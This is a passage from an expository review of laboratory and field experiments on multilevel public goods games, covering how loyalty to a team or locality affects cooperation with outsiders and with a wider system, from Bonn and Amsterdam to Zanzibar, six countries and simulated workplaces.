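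Self, team and system fully conflict in only two rows of the table, those for the Bonn students with a common return of 0.3 and the British participants with 0.45. For the German residents, the two shared accounts produced the same total when the common return was 0.25. When it was 0.5, a teammate received as much from a euro in the common account as from a euro in the team account. Residents could then choose the common account over the team account and help the other district without giving their teammates less, which makes it easier to be generous.

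### How much of this is loyalty?

When the team and common accounts produce the same total, experimenters have often taken a preference for the team account as a sign of loyalty. The Bonn students and the British participants showed this preference, but the German residents did not. In this case, though, the team account also returns more to the giver and needs fewer people to cooperate, so someone with no attachment to the team could prefer it for either reason.

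Gallier and colleagues tested loyalty more directly by telling half the participants that their teammates lived in the same district. This made little difference on average. When the common return doubled, participants who had not been told gave €1.76 more to the common account, and those who had been told gave €1.60 more. The second increase was 10 per cent smaller, but the experiment could reliably detect only a gap of about 30 per cent or more, so a modest effect of loyalty is still possible.

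Attachment to the district did matter when residents knew that their teammates were neighbours. At the lower common return, residents who were more attached than the median participant gave the team account €3.30, compared with €2.52 from less attached residents. When residents didn't know, the two groups gave about the same. The more attached residents still gave more to the common account when it became more productive. The increase was €1.34 if they knew their teammates were neighbours and €1.74 if they didn't, a difference that was not statistically significant.

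People also use a shared account when they have no material reason to choose it. When both shared accounts return 0.6, a token in the team account does as much for the giver and her teammates as one in the common account, but nothing for the other team. British participants still put 32 per cent of their tokens in the team account. They may have wanted to exclude outsiders. However, they also put 27 per cent in the common account when its return was only 0.15, which was worse for the giver, her team and the system's total. Catola and colleagues suggest that a concern for fairness may explain this, since only the common account benefits everybody. A habit of spreading tokens across accounts might also explain part of both results. Confusion cannot fully explain them, because participants who did well on the comprehension questions behaved in the same way.

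Total giving can be a poor guide to how well the system is doing. When Catola and colleagues added the common account with a return of 0.15, contributions rose from 61 to 72 per cent of the endowment. But each token in the new account produced only 1.2 tokens for the system, whereas a token in the team account produced 2.4. The averages imply that income per person fell from 18.6 tokens to 16.9. (The increase in total giving was not significant among the participants who best understood the task.)

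### Opening a team account

Catola and colleagues started with a team account and added a common one. Pilgrim and colleagues started with a common account and added a team one, and their experiment is the clearest test of whether a local option diverts people from cooperating with everybody. They recruited participants online and analysed 171 groups of six, each made up of two teams of three. They told players that the game could last up to 25 rounds, and it ended after 20.

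In each round, a player had one coin, which she could keep to earn 1, put in her team's account or put in the common account. Everyone received a bonus of 2, including those who had kept their coins, but only if at least four of the six players put their coins in the common account. Each member of a team received 2 only if at least two of its three members used the team account. Extra coins did not increase either bonus.

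Pilgrim and colleagues assigned 57 groups to each of three conditions. The first had only the common account, the second added the team accounts, and the third had both, with the common bonus raised to 2.5.

With thresholds, the game has more than one equilibrium. Suppose four people give to the common account and the other two keep their coins. If one of the four also kept hers, she would gain 1 but lose the bonus of 2. If one of the keepers gave, he would lose 1 and add nothing. Nobody can gain by changing only their own choice, so this is an equilibrium. Everyone keeping their coins is also an equilibrium, because a single coin cannot reach any threshold. With only the common account, there are no other equilibria in which players don't randomise.

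Team accounts add several more. This table lists the possible patterns and the total that all six players earn in one round.

| Equilibrium | Total with a common bonus of 2 | Total with a common bonus of 2.5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Everyone keeps | 6 | 6 |
| Two give to one team's account, four keep | 10 | 10 |
| Two give to each team's account, two keep | 14 | 14 |
| Four give to the common account, two keep | 14 | 17 |
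| Four give to the common account, two give to one team's account | 18 | 21 |

With equal bonuses, four coins produce as much in the two team accounts as in the common account, so local cooperation is not wasteful in itself. The system loses when players split their coins in a way that misses the thresholds. For example, if three players give to the common account and one player in each team gives to the team account, five of the six players have contributed but nobody receives a bonus.

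The best outcome is hard to reach for a different reason. It requires the two local contributors to be on the same team, whose members each earn 4, while the members of the other team earn 2. Each team would prefer to be the one that earns more, and the players had no way to discuss which team it would be.

The local option did divert cooperation:

| | Common account only | With team accounts | With team accounts and a higher common bonus |
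|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Coins in the common account | 68.1% | 44.7% | 60.7% |
| Coins in the player's own team account | – | 26.9% | 12.1% |
| Coins kept | 31.9% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Average earnings over the game, in coins | 34.6 | 32.4 | 41.6 |

Adding the team accounts cut common investment by about a third. The share of coins that people kept hardly changed, so almost all the coins that went to the teams would otherwise have gone to the common account. The group reached the common threshold in 71.4 per cent of rounds without the team accounts and in 43.2 per cent with them. Teams reached their own thresholds only 25.8 per cent of the time, which did not make up for the common thresholds that the group missed.

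Players earned slightly less on average when team accounts gave them an extra way to earn money. They earned about 74 per cent of the highest possible total with only the common account, and 54 per cent after the team accounts opened.

Raising the common bonus from 2 to 2.5 brought most of the common investment back. The coins came from the team accounts rather than private holdings, as in the German and British studies, which used different rules. Pilgrim and colleagues suggest that the higher bonus made the common account more attractive in itself, and that it may also have made that account the obvious one for everyone to coordinate on. Their experiment does not separate these two effects.

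Giving to the common account fell over the 20 rounds in all three conditions, and more people kept their coins. Giving to the team account rose slightly when the bonuses were equal. Most players took the same action in more than two-thirds of rounds, rather than calculating the best reply to the others each time. In groups that kept succeeding, usually the same people contributed and the same few kept their coins.

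### Success and identification

Before the game and after every fifth round, Pilgrim and colleagues asked players to drag a circle marked "Me" towards a circle that stood for their team, the other team or the whole group of six. They used the position of the "Me" circle to score how much the player identified with each group, from 0 to 100.

Players began with scores of about 92 or 93 for their own team and 90 for the whole group. In the first round, those who identified more with the whole group than with their team were more likely to choose the common account over the team account. The effect was modest and only just statistically significant.

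Players also tended to identify more with a group after reaching the threshold at its level. Failures became more common as the game went on, and identification with all the groups fell overall. Success and identification can therefore reinforce each other, as people who feel part of a group contribute to it, succeed together and feel closer still. A few failures can reverse this, so that people identify less with the group and contribute less to it.

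However, Pilgrim and colleagues did not assign groups to succeed or fail. A group with more cooperative people might both reach its thresholds more often and grow closer, so the correlation cannot show how much of the change success caused.

Before play began, players who knew they would have team accounts gave the other team an average score of 47 or 50, whereas players with only the common account gave it 63. Both groups of players identified with the whole group about equally. Pilgrim and colleagues had not planned this comparison. They suggest that the team account made the other team look more like competitors, because its members might now withhold coins from the common account. Players in all three conditions knew the same team names, so the names alone cannot explain the difference in scores.

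### Punishment at two levels

In many ordinary public goods experiments, people cooperate more when they can punish free-riders, usually by paying to reduce another player's earnings. In *Cooperation, punishment, and group change in multilevel public goods experiments*, Otten, Buskens and colleagues (2024) tested whether the option to punish also increases cooperation when the game has two levels. Some participants played a single-group game before the multilevel one, and others played the multilevel game first.

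Punishment was less effective in the multilevel game, where it increased cooperation only among people who had already played a single-group game. Otten and colleagues conclude that it helps to start with a single group.

A likely reason is that punishment needs a rule that people agree on. In a single-group game, the person who gives nothing is the obvious target. With two levels, someone who gives everything to her team may look generous to her teammates and selfish to everyone else. If the two teams punish different things, the penalties can push people towards different accounts. Playing the simpler game first may give people a shared idea of what they owe each other. In real organisations, though, the first small group is often the team, and people may learn there to look after the team.

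### Larger groups and other societies

With six or eight players, one person's choice can easily decide whether the group succeeds, which is almost never true of one person's effect on the climate. Pilgrim and colleagues think their small groups may partly explain why people gave so much to the common account. It is less clear how group size would change the effect of a local option. If people feel they make no difference to a global problem, a local project where they do make a difference may draw even more of them away.

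The sums were also small, far below what people risk when they choose between their department and their company. A coin in Pilgrim and colleagues' game was worth five pence, and a British participant in Catola and colleagues' study divided tokens worth 25 pence in all. The German residents had €8 at stake in each decision and still took money from the team account when the common return improved, so this pattern does not depend on trivial stakes.

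Most of the participants were also from Western countries, and Pilgrim and colleagues warn that even the direction of their effects might differ elsewhere. In *Is There a Bias Toward Contributing to Local Public Goods?*, Blackwell and McKee (2010) ran a three-account game in the United States, Russia and Kazakhstan and found significant differences in contributions. Other researchers have compared six countries.

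### Subgroups that share a fishery

A shared resource turns the problem around, because people cooperate by taking less. Javaid (2017), in *Cooperation, Common pool resources and incentives at the sub-group level*, a preliminary draft, reports an experiment with 720 fishermen and other users of marine resources in Zanzibar. They played in groups of six, each with two subgroups of three, and decided how much to extract from an imaginary fishery. Whatever they left in it earned money for the group. Each group played one of four games for five rounds:

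- **Labels only.** All six people shared the earnings from conservation equally, so the subgroups had no effect on anyone's payoff.
- **Competition.** The subgroup that extracted less received 75 per cent of the conservation earnings, and the other received 25 per cent.
- **Unequal shares.** One subgroup, chosen at random, always received 75 per cent.
- **Nested resources.** Each subgroup had a local resource of its own, and both could also extract from a larger global one. It was best for a subgroup to conserve its own resource and take from the global one.

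With labels only, groups extracted an average of 803 tokens, 40 per cent of the maximum. Competition reduced extraction to 677 tokens, while unequal shares made no significant difference (825 tokens). With nested resources, extraction rose to 1,162 tokens, 58 per cent of the maximum.

Rivalry between subgroups therefore helped the whole group when a subgroup could win only by conserving more. In the nested game, loyalty to the subgroup gave people a reason to conserve their own waters and take from the waters everyone shared. But this game also had more than one resource, so the subgroups' interests may not explain all of the increase in extraction. Extraction also fell slightly over the five rounds of the nested game while it rose in the game with labels only, so the gap between the two games might have been smaller in a longer experiment.

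## Laboratory experiments in which helping the team can hurt outsiders

In the intergroup Prisoner's Dilemma, contributing both helps teammates and hurts rivals, so researchers cannot tell from the game which of the two a contributor wants.

### Two ways to help the team

In 2008, Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv introduced the intergroup Prisoner's Dilemma–Maximizing Difference game, which separates the desire to help one's own team from the desire to harm the other team. Each player can keep her tokens or put them in either of two pools. Both pools help her team equally and cost her the same, but one of them also harms the other team.

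Suppose that there are two teams of three and that a token is worth 2 to a player who keeps it. One token then has these effects:

| Where the token goes | The player gets | Each teammate gets | Each rival gets | Team total | System total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Kept | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Harmless pool | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Harmful pool | 1 | 1 | −1 | 3 | 0 |

A selfish player keeps the token. A player who only wants to help her team has no reason to prefer the harmful pool, since her teammates get 1 each from either pool. Another player might choose it to hurt the rivals or to put her own team as far ahead as possible.

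Halevy and colleagues found that players contributed almost exclusively to the harmless pool. When teammates could talk before playing, they gave more to the harmless pool but no more to the harmful one. Talking had also raised contributions in Goren and Bornstein's experiment, where every contribution hurt the other side. Players in that experiment may have wanted mainly to help their teammates, but they had no harmless way to do it.

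In a later experiment, Halevy and colleagues had two teams of three play repeatedly. Half the groups first went through a period of peaceful coexistence, and the other half a period of heightened conflict. Giving players a way to help their own team without harming the other team significantly reduced conflict between the teams.

Newly created teams have no history of dislike, so Weisel and Böhm (2015), in *“Ingroup love” and “outgroup hate” in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, used football fans and supporters of political parties. Hostility still played only a small part when expressing it meant taking money from the rivals. It mattered more when players could express dislike by declining to help the other team, especially if there was strong enmity between the groups. An experiment that offers only a harmful pool can therefore miss some of the hostility people feel. Withholding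 help also hurts the system, because the rivals go without help they could have had.

### Adding an option that helps everyone

The Maximizing Difference game has no common account, so players cannot show universal cooperation. Aaldering, Ten Velden and colleagues (2018) ran three experiments that included a common account, reported in *Parochial cooperation in nested intergroup dilemmas is reduced when it harms out-groups*. In the first two, students played in teams of four within a system of eight and divided ten tokens among a private, a team and a common account. Each student played one of two versions of the game, which differed only in whether giving to the team account harmed the other team. The table shows the payoffs from one token, in euros.

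| Account | The player gets | Each teammate gets | Each outsider gets | System total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Private | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Team, harmless version | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Team, harmful version | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.25 | 1.00 |
| Common | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.00 |

In the harmless version, the two shared accounts are equally good for the system. In the harmful version, a token in the team account gives the team €2 but takes €1 from the other team, so the system as a whole gains no more than if the player had kept the token.

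People gave about a quarter less to their team when doing so hurt the other one:

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---:|---:|
| Participants analysed | 101 | 174 |
| Tokens to the team, harmless version | 3.72 | 3.56 |
| Tokens to the team, harmful version | 2.75 | 2.74 |
| Fall | 26% | 23% |

So most of the giving to the team remained, even though these students could have used a common account that hurt nobody. Across the two versions, about two-thirds of participants in each experiment gave more to the team than to the common account, and fewer than a fifth did the reverse. Price may explain some of this preference. Aaldering and colleagues describe the two accounts as equally costly to the giver, but by their figures a token cost its owner €0.50 in the team account and €0.75 in the common one.

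The fall is an average over two kinds of people who behaved differently. Before the game, participants made nine choices about dividing points with a stranger they would never meet. In one choice, they could give each person 500 points, take 560 and give the stranger 300, or take 500 and give the stranger 100. Aaldering and colleagues classed people who mostly chose the first kind of division as prosocial, and those who mostly chose one of the other two as self-interested.

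The prosocial participants gave the team about 2 fewer tokens in the harmful version of the first experiment and about 1.5 fewer in the second. The self-interested participants gave about the same amount in both versions.

The second experiment also tested whether people need to think carefully to avoid harming outsiders. Half the participants first did a tiring task, naming the ink colour of words that spelled a different colour. They behaved no differently from the others, and the same was true in the third experiment.

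In that third experiment, a harmless and a harmful team account were open at the same time, so 169 people each divided €10 among four options. On average, they kept €4.04 and gave €2.94 to the harmless team account, €0.91 to the harmful one and €2.11 to the common account. Seventy-one per cent gave more to the harmless team account than to the harmful one, and 8 per cent did the opposite.

People still put almost a quarter of what they gave to their teams into the harmful account, although the harmless account would have helped their teammates just as much. Some may have wanted to hurt the other team, and others may have been confused or have spread their money out of habit. A euro in the harmless account brought the whole system of eight players €2. A euro in the harmful account brought them either nothing in total or €1, depending on whether each outsider lost €0.50, the figure in the article's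 text, or €0.25, the figure in a table.

This experiment also qualifies the finding about self-interested people. Participants one standard deviation above the average on a scale of prosociality put €2.62 more in the harmless team account than in the harmful one, but those one standard deviation below the average also put €1.44 more in the harmless account. In the first two experiments, avoiding the harm meant giving the team less. Here, people could help their team just as much without hurting anyone, and even the less prosocial mostly did so.

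### When prosocial people feed a conflict

Böhm, Bornstein and Koppel (2014), in *Between-group conflict and other-regarding preferences in nested social dilemmas*, studied concern for others in an experiment with a private, a team and a common account. People who care about others might favour the common account, but they may also be the most willing to make sacrifices for their team. The researchers varied the returns on the two shared accounts, which changed how far the interests of self, team and system conflicted.

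In Böhm and colleagues' first experiment, conflict between the groups led people to cooperate within them, and prosocial people in particular gave to the team account in response. The researchers conclude that, paradoxically, people who care about others may foster conflicts between groups. In the second experiment, prosocial people's choice between the team and common accounts depended on what each would cost them. This supports a theory by Charness and Rabin in which people weigh their own payoff against the welfare of others, so they help less when helping costs more.

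A simple version of this idea shows how the same person can behave so differently from one game to the next. Suppose that a player gives equal weight to her own payoff and to the system's total, and that she faces the returns in Aaldering's experiments. The value to her of each use of a euro is the average of the two:

| Use of a euro | Own payoff | System total | Value to this player |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
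| Keep it | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Harmless team account | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.25 |
| Harmful team account, €0.25 loss | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Common account, return of 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.00 | 1.13 |
| Common account, return of 0.40 | 0.40 | 3.20 | 1.80 |

With a common return of 0.25, the player uses the team account when it is harmless, because it does as much good as the common account at a lower cost to her. If the team account harms outsiders, she switches to the common account, and neither choice requires any special loyalty to her team.

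The model fits the behaviour of prosocial people in the first two Amsterdam experiments but not in the third, where Aaldering and colleagues set the common return at 0.25 for some participants and 0.40 for others. The player in the table would abandon the team account at the higher return. The participants, including the prosocial ones, gave the same amount to the harmless team account in both conditions, so their giving to the team was not just an indirect way of raising everyone's total. In the experiments with three accounts in Bonn, Germany's south-west and the UK, people had moved tokens from the team to the common account when the common return rose. It isn't clear why the Amsterdam students did not.

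Prosocial people in these studies seem more willing to withhold a benefit from outsiders than to take something away from them. In the game Böhm and colleagues used, a token in the team account did outsiders no direct damage, and prosocial people gave readily. They gave much less in Amsterdam when the team account took money from the other side. But this pattern may not be universal. Aaldering and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which prosocial people did help their own side at the other's expense, and they note that many real conflicts offer no easy way to help both sides.

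### What competition does for the team and for the system

Competition between teams can reduce free-riding within them. *The Enhancing Effect of Intergroup Competition on Group Performance* (Bornstein and Erev, 1994) reviews three experiments on this effect. In a laboratory game played once, in which people chose whether to contribute, they cooperated more with their teammates when their team was competing against another. The same happened in the second experiment, which took place outside the laboratory among people in unequal positions who interacted over time and could choose how much effort to make.

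The third experiment found that at least part of the increase came from motivation, as people tried harder when there was another team to beat. Competition could also have this effect by changing the payoffs, since the chance to win a prize may make each member's contribution worth more.

More cooperation within teams does not have to leave anyone better off, however. Take the harmful version of the Amsterdam game, in which each of the eight players starts with €10:

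| What the two teams do | Each member of Team A ends with | Each member of Team B ends with |
|---|---:|---:|
| Everyone keeps | €10 | €10 |
| Team A gives everything to its team account, Team B keeps | €20 | €0 |
| Both give everything to their team accounts | €10 | €10 |
| Both give everything to the common account | €20 | €20 |

When all members of both teams give all their tokens to their own team's account, everyone earns exactly what they would have earned if everyone had kept them. A researcher who measured only contributions to the team would count this as a complete success. If contributions hurt outsiders more, as in the Maximizing Difference example above, everyone would end up poorer than if they had all kept their tokens.

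The students' actual choices led to a similar loss. Aaldering and colleagues sorted participants from the first two experiments into 38 sets of eight, by order of arrival, and calculated what each set would have earned in total. Eight people who kept everything would have had 160 units. Sets that played the harmful version earned about 46 units less than sets that played the harmless one. Each additional prosocial person in a set raised its total by about 6 units.

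A contest can also benefit the whole system if teams compete at something that everyone needs. In Javaid's fishery experiment, a subgroup won by taking less from the shared stock, and the rivalry reduced extraction. The effect on outsiders depends on what a team has to do to win. Part of the extra effort comes from the wish to win, so a designer may be able to get some of it without a prize that one team can gain only at another's expense.

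### Why people sacrifice for a team

Researchers disagree about what motivates parochial cooperation. Aaldering and colleagues tested three theories, two of which imply that people will give more to their team when giving also hurts another team.

Social identity theory holds that people draw part of their self-esteem from the groups they belong to, and so want their group to compare well with others. Aaldering and colleagues inferred that people should give more to the team when this also harms the rivals, since it puts the team further ahead. In all three experiments, people instead gave less when giving harmed the rivals. The theory also suggests that people who identify more strongly with the team should give more. Identification was unrelated to giving in the first experiment and modestly related to it in the second (a correlation of 0.27). In the third, it explained about 3 per cent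 of the variation in giving to the two team accounts together.

These results are evidence against a desire for superiority, but weaker evidence against another part of the social identity approach, which holds that people who identify with a group come to value its members' payoffs like their own. Such a person would want her teammates to do well without needing the other team to do badly.

According to the theory of bounded generalized reciprocity, people help one member of their group because they expect another to help them later, and they avoid a reputation for selfishness because the others might then exclude them. The theory does not attribute this behaviour to hostility towards outsiders. It predicts that people will give more when they expect more from their teammates, and Aaldering and colleagues found this every time. In the third experiment, expectations explained about 30 per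 cent of the variation in giving to each team account.

This evidence supports the theory less strongly than it appears to. In the first experiment, for example, participants stated their expectations only after choosing, so they may have assumed that others would choose as they had. The theory on its own also predicts little difference between the harmless and harmful versions, because the team gains the same amount in both. To explain why prosocial people gave less in the harmful version, Aaldering and colleagues had to add the assumption that such people dislike causing harm.

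Imada, Ito and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperation and crossed categorization in a minimal group context*, found a case that involves no harm and in which the identity and reciprocity theories make different predictions. They assigned each person to two arbitrary groups, so a partner could share both of a participant's groups, one or neither. On their reading of the reciprocity theory, one shared group is enough to show that the partner belongs to the circle of exchange, so a second should not increase cooperation. Social identity theory predicts that each shared group will increase cooperation.

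Each shared group added to it, as social identity theory predicts. But there was also some evidence that people cooperated more with members of their own groups partly because they expected more cooperation from them, which fits the reciprocity theory. Earlier results are also mixed. According to Imada and colleagues, several experiments found that people favour their own group only if they can expect cooperation in return or if their reputation is at stake, for example when the partner also knows that they share a group. Others found favouritism even when participants were anonymous.

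An experiment by Weisel and Zultan on the intergroup Prisoner's Dilemma supports the identity explanation more clearly. People contributed more to the conflict when they saw their group as the target of a threat, and less when they saw themselves as the target. Weisel and Zultan attribute the increase to group identity, possibly together with concern for others' welfare, and conclude that their data rule out reciprocity. How people perceive a conflict may also affect whether they want to hurt the other side. *Perceptions of conflict*, a later experiment that changed only the description of the game, starts from the argument that people's motives depend on whether they see a conflict as between groups or between individuals.

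The third theory comes from evolutionary biology. Cacault, Goette and colleagues (2015), in *Do we harm others even if we don't need to?*, describe its central hypothesis, which is that kindness to one's own group and hostility to other groups evolved together. Groups whose members made sacrifices for each other and also attacked outsiders may have won more wars, and so spread. If the two tendencies did evolve together, people should be especially willing to give when giving both helps their group and hurts outsiders. But the Amsterdam students were less willing to give in that case, and the players in the Maximizing Difference game mostly avoided the harmful pool.

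Evidence from children also suggests that favouritism towards one's own group can exist without hostility to another. *The Ontogeny of the Motivation That Underlies In-Group Bias* used a new game to separate the two. Preschool children already showed favouritism, but hostility developed only after their sixth birthday. The evolutionary hypothesis could still be true, since traits that evolved together can appear at different ages.

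Students' choices in a safe laboratory, with a harmless option on the screen, are also weak evidence of how people behaved in ancient wars. The experiments count against the claim that people need a chance to harm outsiders before they will help their own group, but they are not evidence against other forms of group selection. In Traulsen and Nowak's model, for instance, cooperative groups replace others because they grow and split faster, and no individual attacks anyone.

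## Evidence from six countries and from work organisations

People may treat a team formed for one afternoon differently from the place they live in or the company they work for. Nancy Buchan, Gianluca Grimalda and their colleagues ran the three-account game with adults in the United States, Italy, Russia, Argentina, South Africa and Iran. The team was a group of people from the participant's own area, and the system included people in other countries. In *Social identity mediates the positive effect of globalization on individual cooperation*, Grimalda, Buchan and Brewer (2018) used the results to study whether people with more connections to the rest of the world are more willing to cooperate with it.

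### A world account

The researchers recruited about 200 people in each country. They picked a pair of countries from opposite ends of each of three globalisation rankings: Italy and Argentina for economic links with the rest of the world, the United States and South Africa for social links, and Russia and Iran for political links. In four of the countries, they worked in a large city, such as Milan or Buenos Aires, and in smaller places around it. They filled quotas for age, gender and social class, so the participants were more varied than a class of students, though they did not represent their whole countries.

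Each participant made three decisions, with ten new tokens each time. A token was worth the local equivalent of 50 US cents. In the first decision, participants divided the tokens between themselves and a local account that four people shared. The second decision added a national account, and the third replaced it with a world account. Twelve people shared the world account: the same four locals and two groups of four from two other countries, which the researchers did not name. One token in the third decision had these effects:

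| Account | The player gets | Each neighbour gets | Each person abroad gets | Local total | System total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Personal | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Local | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| World | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 3 |

The interests of self, team and system fully conflict here. Each person ends with 10 if everyone keeps their tokens, 20 if everyone puts them in the local account, and 30 if everyone puts them in the world account.

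A token put in the world account brings the four locals one token in total, the same as if the giver had kept it. But if she would otherwise have put it in the local account, the locals lose one token between them and the people abroad gain two.

Nobody learned the results of one decision before making the next, and the researchers calculated each person's earnings from choices that others had made in earlier sessions. The game therefore measures how willing people are to cooperate before they see what others do. The students in Bonn also favoured the common account at first, but their contributions to it soon fell.

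### Who gave to the world

After the game, participants filled in a questionnaire in which thirty items measured how globalised each person's life was. The items covered how often people used things such as email, and whether they used them to contact others locally, nationally or worldwide. In 2009, the team reported that more globalised people gave more to the world account. Average giving was also higher in more globalised countries, although a pattern among six countries could have many causes.

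The questionnaire also asked how attached people felt to their local community, how strongly they defined themselves as members of it, and how close they felt to the other members. It then asked the same three questions about the nation and "the world as a whole". In every country, people on average identified less with the world than with their locality or their nation. People who identified more strongly with the world gave more to the world account.

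Grimalda and colleagues asked whether this identification explains why globalised people give more. The cosmopolitan hypothesis, as they call it, is that contact with the rest of the world leads people to see everyone as part of their group, and so to cooperate more widely. A rival hypothesis is that contact makes foreigners more noticeable as outsiders and leads people to identify more with their locality or nation.

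The results fit the cosmopolitan hypothesis better. Among people who were similar in age, income, country and other respects, those one standard deviation more globalised gave 0.23 more of their ten tokens to the world. When Grimalda and colleagues also took identification with the world into account, the difference shrank to 0.16 tokens and was no longer statistically significant. They describe this as full mediation, meaning that identification accounts for the whole link. But the evidence supports a partial explanation, because 0.16 is about two-thirds of 0.23 and the estimate is too imprecise to tell whether the remaining difference is real.

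Identification also had a smaller estimated effect on giving to the world in the three more globalised countries, Russia, Italy and the United States, where it was about a quarter as large as in Argentina, South Africa and Iran. The link was strongest in Iran, and there was no clear link in Russia.

People might also give more to the world because they expect others to do so, so the team asked participants how much they thought the others would give. *Global Social Identity and Global Cooperation* (2011) reports that identification with the world predicted giving to it even after controlling for these expectations. Expectations accounted for about 40 per cent of the link between identification and giving.

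These expectations were often too high. People who identified most with the world made errors 0.8 tokens larger in predicting others' contributions to the world account than people who identified with it least. They predicted local and national contributions about as accurately as everyone else.

### Does a wider loyalty replace a narrower one?

When experimenters in Germany and Britain made the common account more productive, people moved tokens to it mainly from the team account. In the six-country study, which compared different people at the same returns, more globalised people gave more to the world mainly by keeping less for themselves. The estimated chance of keeping more than three tokens fell from 61 per cent at the lowest possible globalisation score to 30 per cent at the highest. The estimated chance of giving more than three to the local account fell from 62 to 47 per cent, but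 this drop was not statistically significant.

Grimalda and colleagues conclude that taking part in global networks goes with greater generosity overall and leaves local giving unaffected. The first claim is better supported than the second, because a fall of 15 percentage points could be due to chance or could mean that neighbours receive less when globalised people give to the world.

People who identified most strongly with the world gave 1.34 more tokens to the local account in the first decision than those who identified with it least, and 1.28 more to the national account in the second. The team therefore describes a global identity as inclusive, because it goes with more cooperation at every level and does not replace local loyalty. But the first decision had no world account, so people could help their neighbours without giving the world any less. The result suggests that people who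 feel close to the world are generous to their neighbours, but it does not show which group they would favour when the two compete.

People who identified more strongly with their nation also tended to identify more with the world, and attachment to their locality showed a similar but weaker link. *Local Reasons to Give Globally* (Buchan, Jeong and Ward, 2017), a public goods study in South Korea and the United States, found that strong identification with a local group can extend to the whole world.

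Among people equally attached to their locality and to the world, those who identified most with their nation gave 1.34 fewer tokens to the local account in the first decision than those who identified least. This is hard to explain, since their neighbours were probably also their compatriots. The three attachments usually go together, so the comparison depends heavily on the minority of people for whom they don't.

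Local loyalty had a clearer effect in the third decision. People who felt closest to their locality had nearly three times the odds of those who felt least close of giving above any particular amount to the local account. Moving a token to the local account adds one to the system's total if it comes from the personal account and subtracts one if it comes from the world account. Local loyalty therefore helps the system if more than half of the tokens it attracts would otherwise have stayed in personal accounts.

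The estimates suggest this more favourable outcome. People with strong local attachments seemed to reduce what they kept by more than they reduced their giving to the world. But neither reduction was statistically significant, so it is unclear from the data whether local loyalty helped or harmed the system.

Some people can have an inclusive identity even though favouritism towards compatriots is widespread. *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* describes a study in which 18,411 people played a Prisoner's Dilemma with partners from their own nation, partners from other nations and partners whose nation they didn't know. They cooperated more with their compatriots, and this favouritism was similarly strong in every nation and for both private and public choices.

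When someone cooperates with a foreign partner in a Prisoner's Dilemma, the benefit goes to the foreigner, whereas a token put in the world account in the other game returns a third of its total value to the giver and her neighbours. The countries in that game also had no names, so participants had no particular nation to like or distrust.

### What the correlations can show

The six-country team did not assign people to live more globalised lives or to feel closer to the world, so the results may have other explanations. One is that giving affected people's answers to the questionnaire, which they filled in after making their decisions. Someone who has just put six tokens in an envelope marked "World" may be more willing to say that she feels close to the world.

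Another possible explanation is that a third trait, such as general generosity, makes people both identify with the world and give to it. Grimalda and colleagues checked whether participants had donated to disaster or poverty relief. Donors did not give significantly more to the world account, which counts against a simple version of this explanation, although two questions about donations are a rough measure of generosity. People who belonged to a voluntary association gave slightly more, but this link was weaker than the one with globalisation.

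Measuring people's identity months before measuring their cooperation would help establish which came first, but such studies lose many people. In the first experiment of *Behavioral evidence for global consciousness transcending national parochialism*, run in the United States and five Asian societies, only 1,449 of 6,138 participants returned for the second round about three months later.

Experiments that change how people see their group give better evidence of cause. Wit and Kerr did this by drawing attention to the subgroup or the collective, but their participants were together for only one session. A brief prompt may not work outside the laboratory. When some of the six-country researchers later drew people's attention to the global side of the COVID-19 pandemic, donations did not rise at the local, national or global level. An identity formed over years of travel, work and friendship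 may have effects that a short message does not.

Choices in these games also predict behaviour outside them only weakly. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez reviewed studies that compared the two and found an average correlation of 0.14. Some individual studies found clearer links. For example, among 49 groups of forest users in Ethiopia, those with more people who cooperated when others did also managed their forests better.

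### Helping another team at work

In a company, the team is often a department or a project group, and the system is the whole firm. Organisation researchers call a group of teams a multiteam system when the teams depend on each other and pursue a shared goal as well as their own. For example, an ambulance crew and a surgical team have different jobs, but both want the patient to survive.

In *The Effects of Multi-Level Group Identification on Intergroup Cooperation and Performance*, Brown, Sprinkle and Way studied whether loyalty to a work group makes people more or less willing to help another group in the same firm. They recruited 216 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each person belonged to a group of three in an imaginary company with three such groups.

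Brown and colleagues described some groups and companies so that they were easier to identify with than others. Some participants worked for Dynamatic, which had an attractive culture and a good reputation, and others for Zenadrone, whose logo resembled a toxic-waste symbol. Within their company, participants belonged to either the appealing Group Proton or the less appealing Group Nulliset.

The job was to decode strings of letters into numbers in four rounds of four minutes. Each round had two parts:

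- **Work for the team.** Participants first decoded eight strings. Each correct string paid 10 cents to every member of their group, including themselves.
- **A choice.** They could spend the remaining time working for themselves at 10 cents a string, or help another group. If they helped, they received 5 cents a string and so did each of the other group's three members.

Helping therefore halved a person's own pay but doubled the company's total. Participants with the more appealing group chose to help another group in 33 per cent of the rounds that counted for pay, compared with 15 per cent for participants with the less appealing group. The company description made a smaller difference (27 per cent compared with 21). The two effects reinforced each other, so people helped most when both the group and the company were appealing.

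Team loyalty may have led participants to help outsiders here because doing so took nothing away from the team. Participants had already finished the work that benefited their own group when they chose whether to help, and the help came out of their private earnings. They also received no information about how the other groups were doing. Brown and colleagues found that people who saw more competition between the groups helped less, while people who cared more about the company as a whole helped more. In a real workplace, helping another department often takes time away from one's own, so team loyalty could make employees less willing to help.

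The descriptions may also have changed things other than identification. People may work more generously for a pleasant-sounding employer even if they feel no attachment to it. Ratings of identification rose as intended, but only by about half a point on a five-point scale.

People who chose to help also worked more slowly, decoding 4.65 strings a minute after making the choice, compared with 5.73 for people who chose to work for themselves. Brown and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the decision to cooperate. However, the gap was almost as large in the first part of the round (4.78 compared with 5.79), when everyone was working for their own group. Participants may have decided to help before the round began, or slower workers may have been more willing to help because they had less to lose.

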